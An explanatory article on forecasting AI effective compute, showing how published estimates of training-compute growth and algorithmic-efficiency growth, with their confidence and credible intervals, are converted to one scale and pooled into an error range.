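# Combining Uncertain Growth Rates into Error Ranges for Effective Compute

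## Effective compute, growth rates and what an error range means

Effective compute measures the computation used to train an AI system, counting better algorithms and data as extra computation. Developers train an AI model by running a very large number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) over a body of data, and more operations generally produce a more capable model. Researchers also keep finding ways to reach the same capability with fewer operations. Effective compute combines both kinds of progress in one number. Forecasters use it to estimate when AI systems might reach a given level of ability. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes earlier forecasting models that calculate effective compute by multiplying software efficiency by training compute.

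Effective compute is hard to measure because developers often keep their training compute secret and nobody observes algorithmic efficiency directly. A forecast therefore needs a range as well as a central figure.

### Training compute times efficiency

The definition is a product:

E = C × A

E is effective compute and C is training compute, the number of FLOP in the training run. A is algorithmic efficiency, the factor by which the training compute needed for a fixed performance has fallen since some reference year. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP when reaching any given performance takes a tenth of the compute it took in the reference year. Then A is 10 and E is 10²⁷ FLOP, the compute needed to build an equally good model with the reference year's methods. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a safety policy the company has since replaced, similarly defined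 a K-fold increase in effective compute as the performance improvement from multiplying the baseline model's training compute by K.

"Algorithmic" is a slightly misleading word for A, because cleaner or better-chosen training data also lowers the compute needed for a given performance, and most measurements cannot separate its effect from that of better algorithms. Some writers prefer "software progress" for this reason, including one in a 2026 post in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends.

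Because A is a single number, the definition also assumes that a new method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a huge one. On a graph of capability against the logarithm of training compute, every innovation then shifts the whole line to the left without changing its slope. In practice, the proportion saved sometimes varies with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) replaces the single number with a function f(C), chosen so that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. In one of its comparisons, which the Epoch AI post reproduces, a modern transformer (the design behind today's language models) was 6.3 times as compute-efficient as an older design, the LSTM, at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The simple product is still the usual starting point, but A is a fixed number only for a stated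 scale of training.

### Growth rates add

If training compute grows fivefold in a year and efficiency doubles, effective compute grows tenfold. Multiplying central figures like this is easy, but multiplying uncertain ones is awkward, so analysts take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

log₁₀ E = log₁₀ C + log₁₀ A

Write this equation for two successive years and subtract the first from the second. What remains on each side is a yearly increase in a logarithm, which is the definition of a growth rate. With g for growth rate,

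g_E = g_C + g_A

The natural unit for growth in effective compute is the order of magnitude (OOM), a factor of ten. A quantity that grows by 1 OOM a year grows tenfold a year.

Sources give growth rates in at least four equivalent forms. The table shows growth of 5× a year in each.

| Form | From the yearly multiple m | For 5× a year |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly multiple | m | 5× |
| OOM a year | log₁₀ m | 0.699 |
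| Natural-log rate | ln m | 1.609 |
| Doubling time in months | 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln m | 5.2 |

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a public dashboard, gives the growth in training compute of frontier language models since 2020 in three of the four forms: 5× a year, a doubling every 5.2 months, or 0.7 OOM a year. The fourth, the natural-log rate, appears mostly in papers with equations and is the easiest to misread. A rate of 1.609 means growth of 5× a year, not 1.6× or 161%. Dividing it by 2.303, the natural logarithm of ten, gives OOM a year.

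Growth rates can be added only in the two logarithmic forms. Multiples have to be multiplied, and doubling times can be neither added nor multiplied. For example, if two quantities each double every six months, their product doubles every three months. This difference matters when describing faster or slower progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the example of a year's progress made up of 3× more compute and 3× better efficiency, a 9× gain. Doubling that rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, which gives 81×, not 18×. In logarithms, the rate doubles from 0.95 to 1.91 OOM a year.

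### The 7.5-million-fold estimate

Hernandez and Brown (2020) at OpenAI made an early attempt to combine the two trends. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, they estimated that the effective compute available to the largest AI experiments rose by a factor of 7.5 million between 2012 and 2018.

The first of their two factors, a 300,000-fold rise in training compute, came from OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 analysis of selected training runs that were well known, large for their time and documented well enough for an estimate. They measured the second factor, a 25-fold gain in efficiency, themselves by comparing the compute used to train AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, with the compute later designs needed to match its accuracy. AlexNet needed 266 teraflop/s-days (one teraflop/s-day is a trillion operations a second for a day). ShuffleNet, the most efficient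 design in their data through 2018, needed 10.8. They left out the paper's better-known figure of 44× because it belongs to a 2019 model and the calculation stops in 2018.

In logarithms the estimate reads 5.48 + 1.40 = 6.88 OOM. Physical compute supplied about four fifths of the growth.

Hernandez and Brown gave no error range for the 7.5 million, but they called that part of the paper more speculative than the rest. They thought 25× was probably too low. Efficiency in machine translation had improved about 60-fold in three years. Their method also measures progress only after a capability exists, so it misses the compute that AlexNet itself saved compared with scaling up its predecessors. They suggested that such first-time advances might be worth 100× or more. But 25× could also be too high, because image classification might not be typical of AI as a whole.

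The paper gives enough detail to show how uncertain the total is. AlexNet had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data. If training had stopped there, the 44× would have been 30×, and by the same arithmetic the 25× would have been about 17×, which brings the total down to some 5 million. A small change in how the learning rate varied during the newer models' training often raised their measured efficiency by a factor of two to four. Dividing the 25× by four brings the total below 2 million. Multiplying the original total by the suggested 100× for new capabilities raises it to 750 million. These are single adjustments and not a proper error range, but they already span more than two and a half orders of magnitude.

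Later writers have mostly kept multiplying central estimates. Anthropic multiplied 4.2× for compute, 2.8× for algorithms and 3× for improvements made after the main training to get 35× a year, again without a range. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) multiplied 1.5× for hardware, 2.5× for investment and 3× for algorithms, and rounded the result down to 10× a year. They warned in a footnote that the uncertainties compound and that the true rate could be significantly larger or smaller, but did not calculate by how much.

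### What an error range states

The basic measure of uncertainty is the standard deviation, which describes how far values typically lie from their average and is calculated as the square root of the average squared distance. Many errors roughly follow the normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve, in which 90% of the probability lies within 1.645 standard deviations of the centre and 95% within 1.96. Suppose compute growth is 0.70 OOM a year with a standard deviation of 0.05. The 90% range is then 0.62 to 0.78 OOM, or about 4.1× to 6.1× a year, and the 95% range is about 4.0× to 6.3×. Both ranges describe the same uncertainty, so the widths of two ranges can be compared directly only if their percentages match.

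A range for a growth rate usually describes uncertainty in the slope of the trend. Next year's largest training run could fall outside the range projected from it, because the scatter of individual models around the trend is much wider than the uncertainty in the slope.

Most published ranges are confidence intervals. A 90% confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals would cover the true value 90% of the time over many repeated samples of data. More data generally gives a narrower interval. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* reports that the training compute of notable models grew 4.1× a year from 2010 to May 2024, with a 90% interval of 3.7× to 4.6×. For the period after February 2022 alone, the estimate was similar, at 4.4×, but the interval was 1.5× to 11.8×, which is more than nine times as wide when measured in OOM.

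A 90% credible interval is a range to which a person or a model assigns a 90% probability of containing the true value. A forecaster who expects power shortages to delay new data centres might look at the same compute trend and give a 90% credible interval of 2.5× to 5.5× for next year's growth. Repeated sampling of past models would not produce that range, because it rests partly on information that is not in the dataset. The Epoch AI post on software progress similarly gives a best guess of 10× a year, with an 80% credible interval of 2× to 50×.

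People routinely read confidence intervals as credible intervals, and anyone who treats a published interval as a probability distribution in a calculation does the same. This is often harmless, but it assumes that the statistical model behind the interval is right and that the analyst knows nothing relevant beyond the data.

The wide interval from 2022 onwards also shows why a normal distribution suits growth multiples poorly. The estimate of 4.4× is 2.9 times the lower end, and the upper end is 2.7 times the estimate, so the interval is nearly symmetrical in ratios but very lopsided in differences. A normal distribution centred on 4.4× and equally wide would put about 8% of its probability below zero, where a growth multiple has no meaning. The usual remedy is the lognormal distribution, which describes a quantity whose logarithm is normal. It never goes below zero, and its long upper tail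 pulls the average above the median. For this interval, a lognormal with a median of 4.4× has an average of about 5.4×, so "expected growth" can mean either the median or the average.

Whether a source allows for decline depends on which quantity it makes lognormal. If the yearly multiple is lognormal, the growth rate in OOM is normal and can be negative, which would mean compute or efficiency was shrinking. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) instead makes the growth rate of efficiency lognormal, which rules out any decline.

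Combining two uncertain rates also requires knowing whether their errors are correlated. Compute growth, for example, can be split into growth in spending on chips and growth in chip performance per dollar. If one team estimates spending from company accounts and another estimates performance from chip specifications and prices, the errors are independent, so knowing one wouldn't help predict the other. But suppose an analyst has only the total and subtracts the performance trend from it (in logarithms) to get spending growth. Any overestimate of performance then produces an equal underestimate of spending. These two errors have a correlation of −1, the lowest possible value, and they cancel completely when the analyst adds the parts back together. Positively correlated errors reinforce each other.

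The errors in two estimated growth rates are positively correlated if an overestimate of one tends to come with an overestimate of the other. A correlation between the trends themselves is not enough to show this. Training compute and algorithmic efficiency have both risen for years, so the two series would move together closely even if the errors in their estimated growth rates were unrelated.

### Two published rates

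Two published estimates are enough to work through the calculation. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about 5× a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4× to 6×. For algorithmic efficiency, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This estimate comes from a statistical model fitted to more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023.

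The central estimate of one halving every 8.4 months is 12 ÷ 8.4 = 1.43 halvings a year, so efficiency improves by 2^1.43 = 2.7× a year, or 0.43 OOM. Adding the central estimate of 0.70 OOM a year for training compute gives 1.13 OOM, so effective compute grows about 13.5× a year and doubles every 3.2 months.

The ranges are harder to combine. One is a 90% interval in yearly multiples and the other is a 95% interval in months. The two studies also cover different periods, and we can't tell from either interval whether the errors are independent. How wide is the range around 13.5× a year, and what would make it wider or narrower?

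## Collecting the growth-rate estimates and reading their intervals

The width of the error range depends on which estimates go into it and what their intervals measure. Estimates of compute growth largely agree, but central estimates of efficiency growth run from under 3× to about 60× a year, and researchers have reached very different answers from the same dataset.

### The compute trend

Epoch AI's dashboard update of 5 November 2026 still lists the estimate of 5× a year for frontier language models. The estimate's 90% interval comes from a separate Epoch AI list of key research findings.

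The trend follows the five leading models at each date. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, a related analysis, similarly keeps only language models from 2020 or later that ranked in the top five by training compute at release, which leaves 42 models. An analyst gets a growth rate from such a list by plotting the logarithm of each model's compute against its release date and taking the slope of the best-fitting straight line.

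Epoch estimates the total rise since 2020 at about 10,000-fold. Growth of 5× a year would take 5.7 years to produce that, so the trend line ends around late 2025, a year before the dashboard's latest update, unless the total is rounded very loosely.

Epoch AI used the bootstrap to estimate the intervals in its 2024 analysis, *Training compute of frontier AI models*. The analysts drew 1,000 random resamples from their list of models, in which a model could appear several times or not at all, then refitted the trend to each and took the interval from the spread of the slopes. For language models, they let the trend line bend once, and the best fit put the bend in mid-2020, around the time language models caught up with the largest AI systems of other kinds. After the bend, compute grew 5.0× a year, with an interval of 3.1× to 7.3×. The main text and tables label this a 90% interval, but a line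 in the appendix says the procedure produces 80% intervals. If the appendix is right, the 90% interval would be about 2.7× to 8×. The current interval of 4× to 6× is narrower than either, as one would expect from a longer run of data.

All these intervals assume a particular shape for the trend. For language models, a line that jumps at the break gives 6.7× a year (3.5× to 9.3×) and fits about as well as one that only bends. The shape matters even more for frontier AI systems of all kinds. A single straight line from 2010 to May 2024 gives 5.3× (4.9× to 5.7×). Adding a bend in 2018 lowers the recent rate to 3.3× (2.8× to 4.1×), or to 4.2× (3.6× to 4.9×) if the analyst leaves out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing systems that used exceptional amounts of compute. When the straight and bent lines are fitted to the same data, their 90% intervals don't overlap. The number of leading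 models in the list matters much less. Epoch tried every number from one to twenty and found the rate fairly stable.

Epoch also calculated that an analyst in June 2020 would have found growth of 3.2× a year (2.7× to 3.8×) for notable models and 6.9× a year (5.9× to 8.0×) for frontier models. Growth since then has been about 4× to 5× a year, above the first interval and below the second. Both intervals described past growth reasonably well but would have been poor forecasts for the next few years.

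Resampling covers random mistakes in the compute figures for individual models, because those mistakes add to the scatter around the line. It misses mistakes that grow over time. If analysts underestimated compute for the newest and most secret models by more than for older ones, all 1,000 slopes would be too low.

### Two ways to measure efficiency

One way to measure algorithmic efficiency is to track how much training compute is needed to reach a fixed level of capability over time. The analyst lists the models that reach a chosen score in order of release, keeps each one that used less training compute than any before it, and fits a line to the logarithm of their compute against release date. Hernandez and Brown's comparison with AlexNet was an early example.

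The method needs few assumptions, but usually only a handful of models remain on each line, and the result depends heavily on which model starts it. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. Epoch AI points out in a newsletter post that a naive calculation from this pair gives an efficiency gain of 5¹²× a year, or more than 200 million. More likely, Grok 4 used much more compute than it needed to reach that level.

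The alternative is to fit an equation that relates performance to training resources and release date across all the models. Erdil and Besiroglu introduced this approach in 2022 for image classification. Ho and colleagues, who adapted it to language models, report that Erdil and Besiroglu found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every nine months. That estimate is now mainly of historical interest because it concerns a different kind of AI.

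Fitting an equation uses much more of the data, but a wrong equation gives a wrong rate. The fit also has to separate the effect of more compute from the effect of better methods, and compute has grown at the same time as methods have improved.

### One study, two intervals

The estimate of one halving every 8.4 months comes from the first version of the 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues. They collected more than 400 language models and had enough information to use 231 of them. They measured performance by the loss on three standard collections of text, which is lower when a model predicts the next piece of text better. Because near-duplicates would have made the interval too narrow, they then kept at most three models from any one paper, which removed about 50 more.

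Their equation starts from a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss L from the number of parameters N (the adjustable values inside a model) and the amount of training data D:

L = P / (N × eⁿᵗ)^α + Q / (D × eᵈᵗ)^β

P, Q, α and β are constants, and t is the number of years since the reference year. The factors eⁿᵗ and eᵈᵗ represent algorithmic progress. Each year, better methods make a model perform as if it had more parameters and data than it has. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two effects multiply, and efficiency grows at a natural-log rate of n + d. A halving time of 8.4 months means n + d is about 0.99 per year.

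Ho and colleagues tried about 90 variants of the equation and tested how well each one predicted models left out of the fit. Their preferred variant gave the 8.4-month estimate, with an interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Combining the estimates from the ten best variants gave a similar central estimate, 7.8 months, but a much wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

The version at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has different numbers:

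| Version | Preferred equation | Several equations combined |
|---|---|---|
| First version | 8.4 months (95%: 4.5 to 14.3) | 7.8 months (95%: 1.5 to 17.6) |
| NeurIPS version | 6.1 months (90%: 3.3 to 11.3) | 7.5 months (95%: 1.7 to 22.5) |

The abstract of the first version gives the interval for the preferred equation, rounded to 5 to 14 months. The NeurIPS abstract instead gives 2 to 22 months, which matches the combined interval. Most of the apparent widening therefore comes from reporting a different result in the abstract. The combined interval itself grew only from a 12-fold to a 13-fold span between the two versions. Anson Ho, the paper's first author, attributes the wider interval to updated data, but that explains only a small part of the difference between the abstracts.

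The percentage attached to the interval of 2 to 22 months is also inconsistent. It is 90% in the NeurIPS abstract but 95% in the results section, where the interval is 1.7 to 22.5 months. Ho's table in the 2026 Epoch AI post also uses 95%, with the same interval written as growth of 1.5× to 64× a year. Halving every 22 months is growth of 1.5× a year, and halving every 2 months is 64×. The abstract's 90% is probably a mistake, perhaps carried over from the preferred equation, which has a 90% interval in the NeurIPS version. Some doubt remains because a chart in that version swaps the medians of the preferred and combined results.

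The rounding has a larger effect than the label. A halving time of 1.7 months corresponds to 133× a year, so rounding it to 2 months cut the top of the range in half.

Using 4.5 to 14.3 months as the uncertainty in efficiency growth means assuming that the preferred equation is right. The combined interval includes estimates from other equations, but only ones of the same general kind. It also includes very short halving times, which Ho and colleagues published for transparency while writing that there was reason to be sceptical of them.

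### From 3× to 20× with the same data

Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, rarely last long enough to measure a trend, because models soon reach top marks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by combining 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability score per model. They then assumed a simple relation:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

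Here k is the gain in capability from more compute when the methods and data stay the same, and b reflects how good those methods and data are. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

Estimating k requires models that differ in size but share a training recipe. The researchers had enough data for three such families, all made by Meta: Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6× a year.

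They report a range of 1× to 50× around this figure, though Ho's 2026 table has 2× as the lower end. The range covers three separate 95% intervals, one for each family, so it has no stated probability as a whole: 2× to 10× with the k from Llama, 1× to 10× with Llama 2 and 7× to 50× with Llama 3.1. Each interval also covers only the error in the trend of b over time and treats k as exact, even though k comes from just four models. The estimate is very sensitive to k. With Δb held at 0.297, Llama 2's k of 0.20 gives 4.4× a year and Llama 3.1's k of 0.12 gives 12×.

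The researchers tried several other calculations with the same capability scores:

- Fitting capability to compute and release date together, by ordinary least squares, gave 20× a year (95% interval 7× to 40×).
- Tracking the cheapest model within narrow bands of capability gave anything from 2× to 400×, with a median of about 10×. Most of the ten bands contained about ten models, and fewer still defined each line.
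- Taking k from all models at once, without allowing for release date, gave 2.7× (95% interval 1.1× to 6.5×) for the most capable models. Ho and colleagues expect this to be too low. Later models have both more compute and better methods, and the calculation credits some of the benefit of the methods to compute.

The gap between 2.7× and 20× comes largely from how much progress the analyst attributes to compute and how much to methods. The gap is 0.87 OOM a year, about five times the full width of the 90% interval for compute growth. The 95% intervals are 1.1× to 6.5× for the lower estimate and 7× to 40× for the higher one, and neither contains the other's central estimate.

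### Faster estimates from recent models

Aaron Scher applied the cheapest-model method to models from 2023 to 2025 in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. Scher combined Epoch's compute estimates with capability scores from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, and fitted a separate line for each score threshold. The median slope of these lines was 16× a year. Their average slope, weighted by Scher's judgement, was 1.76 OOM a year, or nearly 60×.

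The estimated growth rate varied widely with the threshold. It was 30,000× a year at 45 points and about 2× at 50 points, where only two models defined the line. The median, 16×, summarizes Scher's data better than the average because it is much less sensitive to such extremes.

Scher's own forecast for the following year was 20×, with an 80% credible interval of 2× to 200×. The interval reflects Scher's reading of the wider literature as well as the fitted lines, and is centred on 20× rather than the median of 16×.

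These figures also measure something slightly different from the efficiency term in effective compute. Scher uses "catch-up" progress to mean how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. A forecast of effective compute depends on how much the largest training runs gain from better methods. Catch-up can be faster because a developer matching an existing model can train on that model's outputs, which isn't possible for a capability that no model has yet reached.

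In the 2026 newsletter post, Anson Ho collected the published estimates for training before fine-tuning, whose error bars together run from about 1.1× to 300× a year. One of these estimates, from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), is 3× a year, with a 95% interval of 2× to 40×. Ho's own best guess is 10× a year, which Ho describes as a loose judgement that could change from one day to the next. It is higher than the 3× from the 2024 paper partly because it is meant to cover all training, including the later stages.

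Ho also gives a reason to doubt a rate this high. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at 10× a year the newer model's methods would be about a million times as efficient, even though the two designs have a lot in common. Better training data and methods that save more compute at larger scales could each explain much of that gain, but Ho isn't sure they are enough.

| Estimate | Method | Central figure | Published range |
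|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024, first version | Preferred equation | Halving every 8.4 months | 4.5 to 14.3 months (95% confidence) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024, NeurIPS version | Several equations combined | Halving every 7.5 months | 1.7 to 22.5 months (95% confidence) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | k from three Llama families | 6× a year | 1× to 50× (span of three 95% intervals) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Least squares | 20× a year | 7× to 40× (95% confidence) |
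| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Cheapest model | 10× a year | 2× to 400× (span across capability bands) |
| MIRI (Scher), 2025 | Cheapest model, then judgement | 16× median; 20× forecast | 2× to 200× around the forecast (80% credible) |
| Epoch AI (Anson Ho), 2026 | Judgement from the literature | 10× a year | 2× to 50× (80% credible) |

### What the intervals leave out

The confidence intervals in the table cover sampling error, which arises because a different selection of models would have given a somewhat different slope. Other errors come from what the data measure or from the equation's assumptions, and collecting more models would not remove them.

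Post-training is one of the largest omissions. After the main training run, developers train a model further, for example on human feedback or on problems that require long chains of reasoning. The 2024 paper leaves out the resulting gains by design. The later estimates include some of them, but the gains can't be measured properly because developers publish very little about how much compute post-training uses. Ho's survey cites an estimate that the first reasoning models achieved a gain equivalent to about 10× more compute on science and mathematics tests. Leaving post-training out makes total progress look too slow. Counting its benefits but not its compute makes progress look too fast, because the model appears to have reached its score with less compute than it actually used.

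Distillation (training a small model on the outputs of a larger one) also makes training appear to need less compute than it did. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute. Researchers usually count only the small model's compute, so the reduction looks like pure algorithmic progress. But distillation requires an existing large model, and it doesn't help a developer surpass that model with the same compute. Ho and colleagues excluded known distilled models from their main 2025 estimate. Including them changed the estimate only from 6× to 5× a year, which is mildly reassuring. However, developers often don't disclose whether they used distillation, so the main estimate may still include distilled models.

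Developers may also tune their models to do well on particular benchmarks, which raises scores more than it raises general ability. Ho and colleagues tested for this by comparing benchmarks on which at least one major developer had published results with benchmarks on which none had. Models scored 0.12 capability units higher on the first group, or about a fifth of a year of progress at the frontier. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced gaps nearly as large, so the difference was not statistically significant. But the comparison covered only 19 benchmarks, and it tested for a difference in level, whereas targeting would inflate the growth rate only if it had become more effective over time. Ho thinks benchmark targeting is a reason to lower the estimates a little.

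### Whitfill's objection about differences between labs

The 2024 equation assumes that every developer has equally good methods at any given date. Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) argues that this assumption is unrealistic and could bias the estimated rate in either direction.

The problem arises because developers choose how much data and compute to use, and the quality of their methods may influence that choice. If developers with better methods also use more data, the estimate of β, the benefit of extra data, will be too large, because the fitted equation doesn't account for differences in method quality and β includes some of their effect. The estimated rate of progress in using data is the yearly improvement divided by β, so it will be too low. If developers with better methods instead feel less need for huge datasets, β will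 be too small and the rate too high.

Whitfill sees arguments for both possibilities but points to one piece of evidence that the published rate is too high. Experiments that vary the amount of data while keeping the methods fixed give a β of about 0.37, roughly nine times the value of about 0.04 from Ho and colleagues' fit. If the yearly improvement is right and only β is wrong, the published rate is about nine times the true rate.

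The factor of nine applies to the logarithmic growth rate, not the yearly multiple. If it applied to the whole of the 2024 estimate, growth would fall from 0.43 to 0.048 OOM a year, or from 2.7× to about 1.12×. The compute needed for a given performance would then halve about every six years instead of every 8.4 months. Dividing the multiple by nine would give 0.3× a year, which would mean methods were rapidly getting worse.

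Whitfill describes the factor as a first-pass figure and notes that the studies could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attributed the difference in β to the scale of the models in their dataset. Whitfill's own equations suggest that selection can't explain the whole gap. The fitted equation has to match the total fall in loss over time, so if it understates the improvement from growing datasets, it overstates the improvement from better methods. Raising a β that is too small therefore lowers the estimated yearly improvement from better methods. In the simplified equation that Whitfill analyses, correcting β from 0.04 to 0.37 would leave no algorithmic progress if datasets in the sample grew by about 12% a year, and negative progress if they grew faster. Datasets probably grew much faster than that, so much of the gap must have another cause.

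Whitfill also simulated the bias, using the real dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study and setting the true natural-log rate of progress to 0.45, or 1.6× a year. The fit returned 0.165, or 1.2× a year, when the quality of a developer's methods had a correlation of 0.5 with dataset size, and 0.93, or 2.5×, when the correlation was −0.5. The exact figures depend on how much developers are assumed to differ, but moderate selection could roughly double the estimated rate or cut it by more than half, and the published interval doesn't account for errors of either kind.

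Ho accepts the criticism and calls it "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of the 2024 estimate. Ho still believes software progress is probably several-fold a year, because different approaches are all consistent with rapid growth. For example, gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 from 2020 but does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Ho calculates that this is an improvement of 2× to 5× a year.

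Whitfill thinks differences between developers affect almost every estimate based on existing models, and recommends experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random. The 2025 estimate of 6× a year partly addresses this problem. It takes k from models that share a recipe, so differences between developers can't distort k, but they can still affect the trend in b, which compares different developers' models over time. The other estimates provide less independent support than it might appear, because Scher and the 2025 paper both rely on Epoch's compute figures.

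### The Bayesian capability index

Epoch maintains an updated version of the 2025 capability scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index. In a report published on 4 November 2026, it moved the index to a Bayesian model, which combines prior assumptions with benchmark data to give a probability distribution for each model's score. According to the report's summary in Epoch AI's *Publications*, the change provides better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between models. The summary doesn't include a new rate of algorithmic progress.

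The change doesn't affect the estimate of 5× a year for training compute, which doesn't use capability scores. It could improve efficiency estimates like those in the 2025 paper, but probably not by much. Epoch AI's data on leading reasoning models already give fairly narrow 90% intervals for the scores. The interval for OpenAI's o1, for example, runs from 140.9 to 143.7, or two to three months of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year. Most of the uncertainty in the 6× estimate comes from k, and reducing that uncertainty would take more families of models that share a recipe and have known training compute.

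## Putting intervals on one scale and pooling rival estimates

To combine published growth estimates, an analyst must first convert each one to a central growth rate and a standard deviation, both in OOM a year. When several studies disagree about one rate, the analyst must also pool their estimates into one. The pooling method can change the width of the range far more than the conversion does.

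### From an interval to a standard deviation

The conversion takes three steps:

1. Turn the central estimate and both ends of the interval into OOM a year. For a yearly multiple m, that is log₁₀ m. For a doubling or halving time of T months, it is 12 × log₁₀ 2 ÷ T, or 3.612 ÷ T.
2. Subtract the lower end from the upper end and halve the result.
3. Divide by 1.645 for a 90% interval or 1.96 for a 95% interval.

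| | Training compute | Algorithmic efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Published estimate | 5× a year | Halving every 8.4 months |
| Published interval | 4× to 6× (90%) | 4.5 to 14.3 months (95%) |
| Centre, OOM a year | 0.699 | 0.430 |
| Ends, OOM a year | 0.602 to 0.778 | 0.253 to 0.803 |
| Half the width | 0.088 | 0.275 |
| Standard deviation | 0.054 | 0.140 |

The efficiency estimate is therefore about 2.6 times as uncertain as the compute estimate.

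This is standard practice in other fields. NIST's *Evaluating uncertainty components*, guidance from the US standards institute, recommends the same division for any quoted confidence interval, unless there are signs that it wasn't calculated from a normal distribution. Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, divides the full width by 3.29 or 3.92, which gives the same result. It tells reviewers to take the logarithm of any ratio first. Cochrane uses natural logarithms, so its standard deviations are 2.303 times as large as they would be in OOM.

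The divisors are meant for large samples. Cochrane notes that intervals for differences in means should come from the t distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal distribution, especially when samples are small. The same is true of trend lines: for the slope of a line fitted to four models, the right divisor for a 95% interval is 4.30, and using 1.96 would more than double the resulting standard deviation.

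### Conversion errors

The easiest mistake is to use the same divisor for both intervals. Using 1.96 for both gives 0.045 for compute, which is 16% too small, and using 1.645 for both gives 0.167 for efficiency, which is 19% too large.

Converting halving times to growth rates reverses the bounds. A shorter halving time means faster progress, so 4.5 months gives the upper end of the growth rate and 14.3 months the lower end. An analyst who forgets to swap them gets a standard deviation of −0.14. Squaring it later removes the minus sign, but any method that treats the two sides of the range separately will put the long tail on the wrong side. Calculating the standard deviation in months and then converting it is a worse mistake. The interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months has a standard deviation of 2.5 months, and 3.612 ÷ 2.5 is 1.44 OOM, ten times the correct figure.

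Even a correct conversion can leave the interval lopsided. The upper end of the efficiency range is 0.373 OOM above the centre, and the lower end is only 0.177 below it. The midpoint of the converted range is 0.528 OOM, or 3.4× a year, although the central estimate is 0.430, or 2.7×. There are several ways to deal with this:

- Keep the centre at 0.430 with a standard deviation of 0.14. The 95% range becomes 1.4× to 5.1× a year, compared with the published 1.8× to 6.4×, so both ends are too low.
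- Move the centre to 0.528. This reproduces both ends but raises the central estimate by a quarter.
- Make the growth rate itself lognormal, with a median of 0.430. The 95% range is then 1.7× to 5.8×, much closer to the published one.

The lognormal works well here because the interval is nearly symmetrical in ratios, with 8.4 months being 1.9 times the lower end and the upper end being 1.7 times 8.4 months. But a simple formula for combining errors needs a single centre and a single standard deviation, usually 0.430 and 0.14. With these values, the formula will slightly understate how fast efficiency might be growing.

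### Pooling rival estimates

Growth in compute and growth in efficiency are different quantities, so they can be added. The figures of 2.7× and 6× a year are both estimates of efficiency growth, so adding them would count the same progress twice and give 16× a year. They have to be pooled into one rate, which normally lies between them, before anything is added to the compute trend.

Two results from the 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues, 2.7× and 20× a year, show how much the method matters. In orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, the centres are 0.43 and 1.30, with standard deviations of 0.197 and 0.193.

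**Inverse-variance weighting** takes an average in which each estimate's weight is one over its squared standard deviation:

pooled rate = Σ(gᵢ ÷ sᵢ²) ÷ Σ(1 ÷ sᵢ²)

standard deviation = 1 ÷ √Σ(1 ÷ sᵢ²)

Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) explain in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of Cochrane's handbook, that these weights minimize the average's uncertainty. Every extra estimate narrows the range. The pooled rate for the two efficiency estimates is 7.5× a year, with a 95% range of 4.0× to 14×.

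That range excludes both of the estimates that went into it. The method assumes that the estimates measure the same quantity and differ only through independent random errors. Neither assumption holds for two calculations that use the same capability scores but divide progress differently between compute and methods. Entering the same study twice would cut the standard deviation by 29% without adding any information. Cochrane similarly warns against counting the same patients twice.

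**Random-effects pooling** allows for disagreement between studies by assuming that their underlying rates vary around a common centre with a standard deviation of τ, on top of each study's own error. The weights become 1 ÷ (sᵢ² + τ²), so a study with a very narrow interval no longer dominates. The most common method, by DerSimonian and Laird, estimates τ by comparing the scatter of the estimates with the scatter expected from their stated errors. For the two efficiency estimates, the measure of scatter is 9.9, compared with about 1 expected from random error alone. This makes τ 0.58 OOM, three times either stated standard deviation, and the 95% range becomes 1.0× to 52×.

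Measurement scientists call this excess scatter "dark uncertainty" because it shows up only when someone compares the results. In an example from the *NIST Consensus Builder User's Manual* (Koepke, Lafarge and colleagues, 2020), six national laboratories measured the same pollutant in sediment, and the scatter in their results was almost three times their typical stated uncertainty. Random-effects pooling gave a standard uncertainty of 0.77 nanograms per gram, whereas inverse-variance weighting would have given 0.18 by the formula above.

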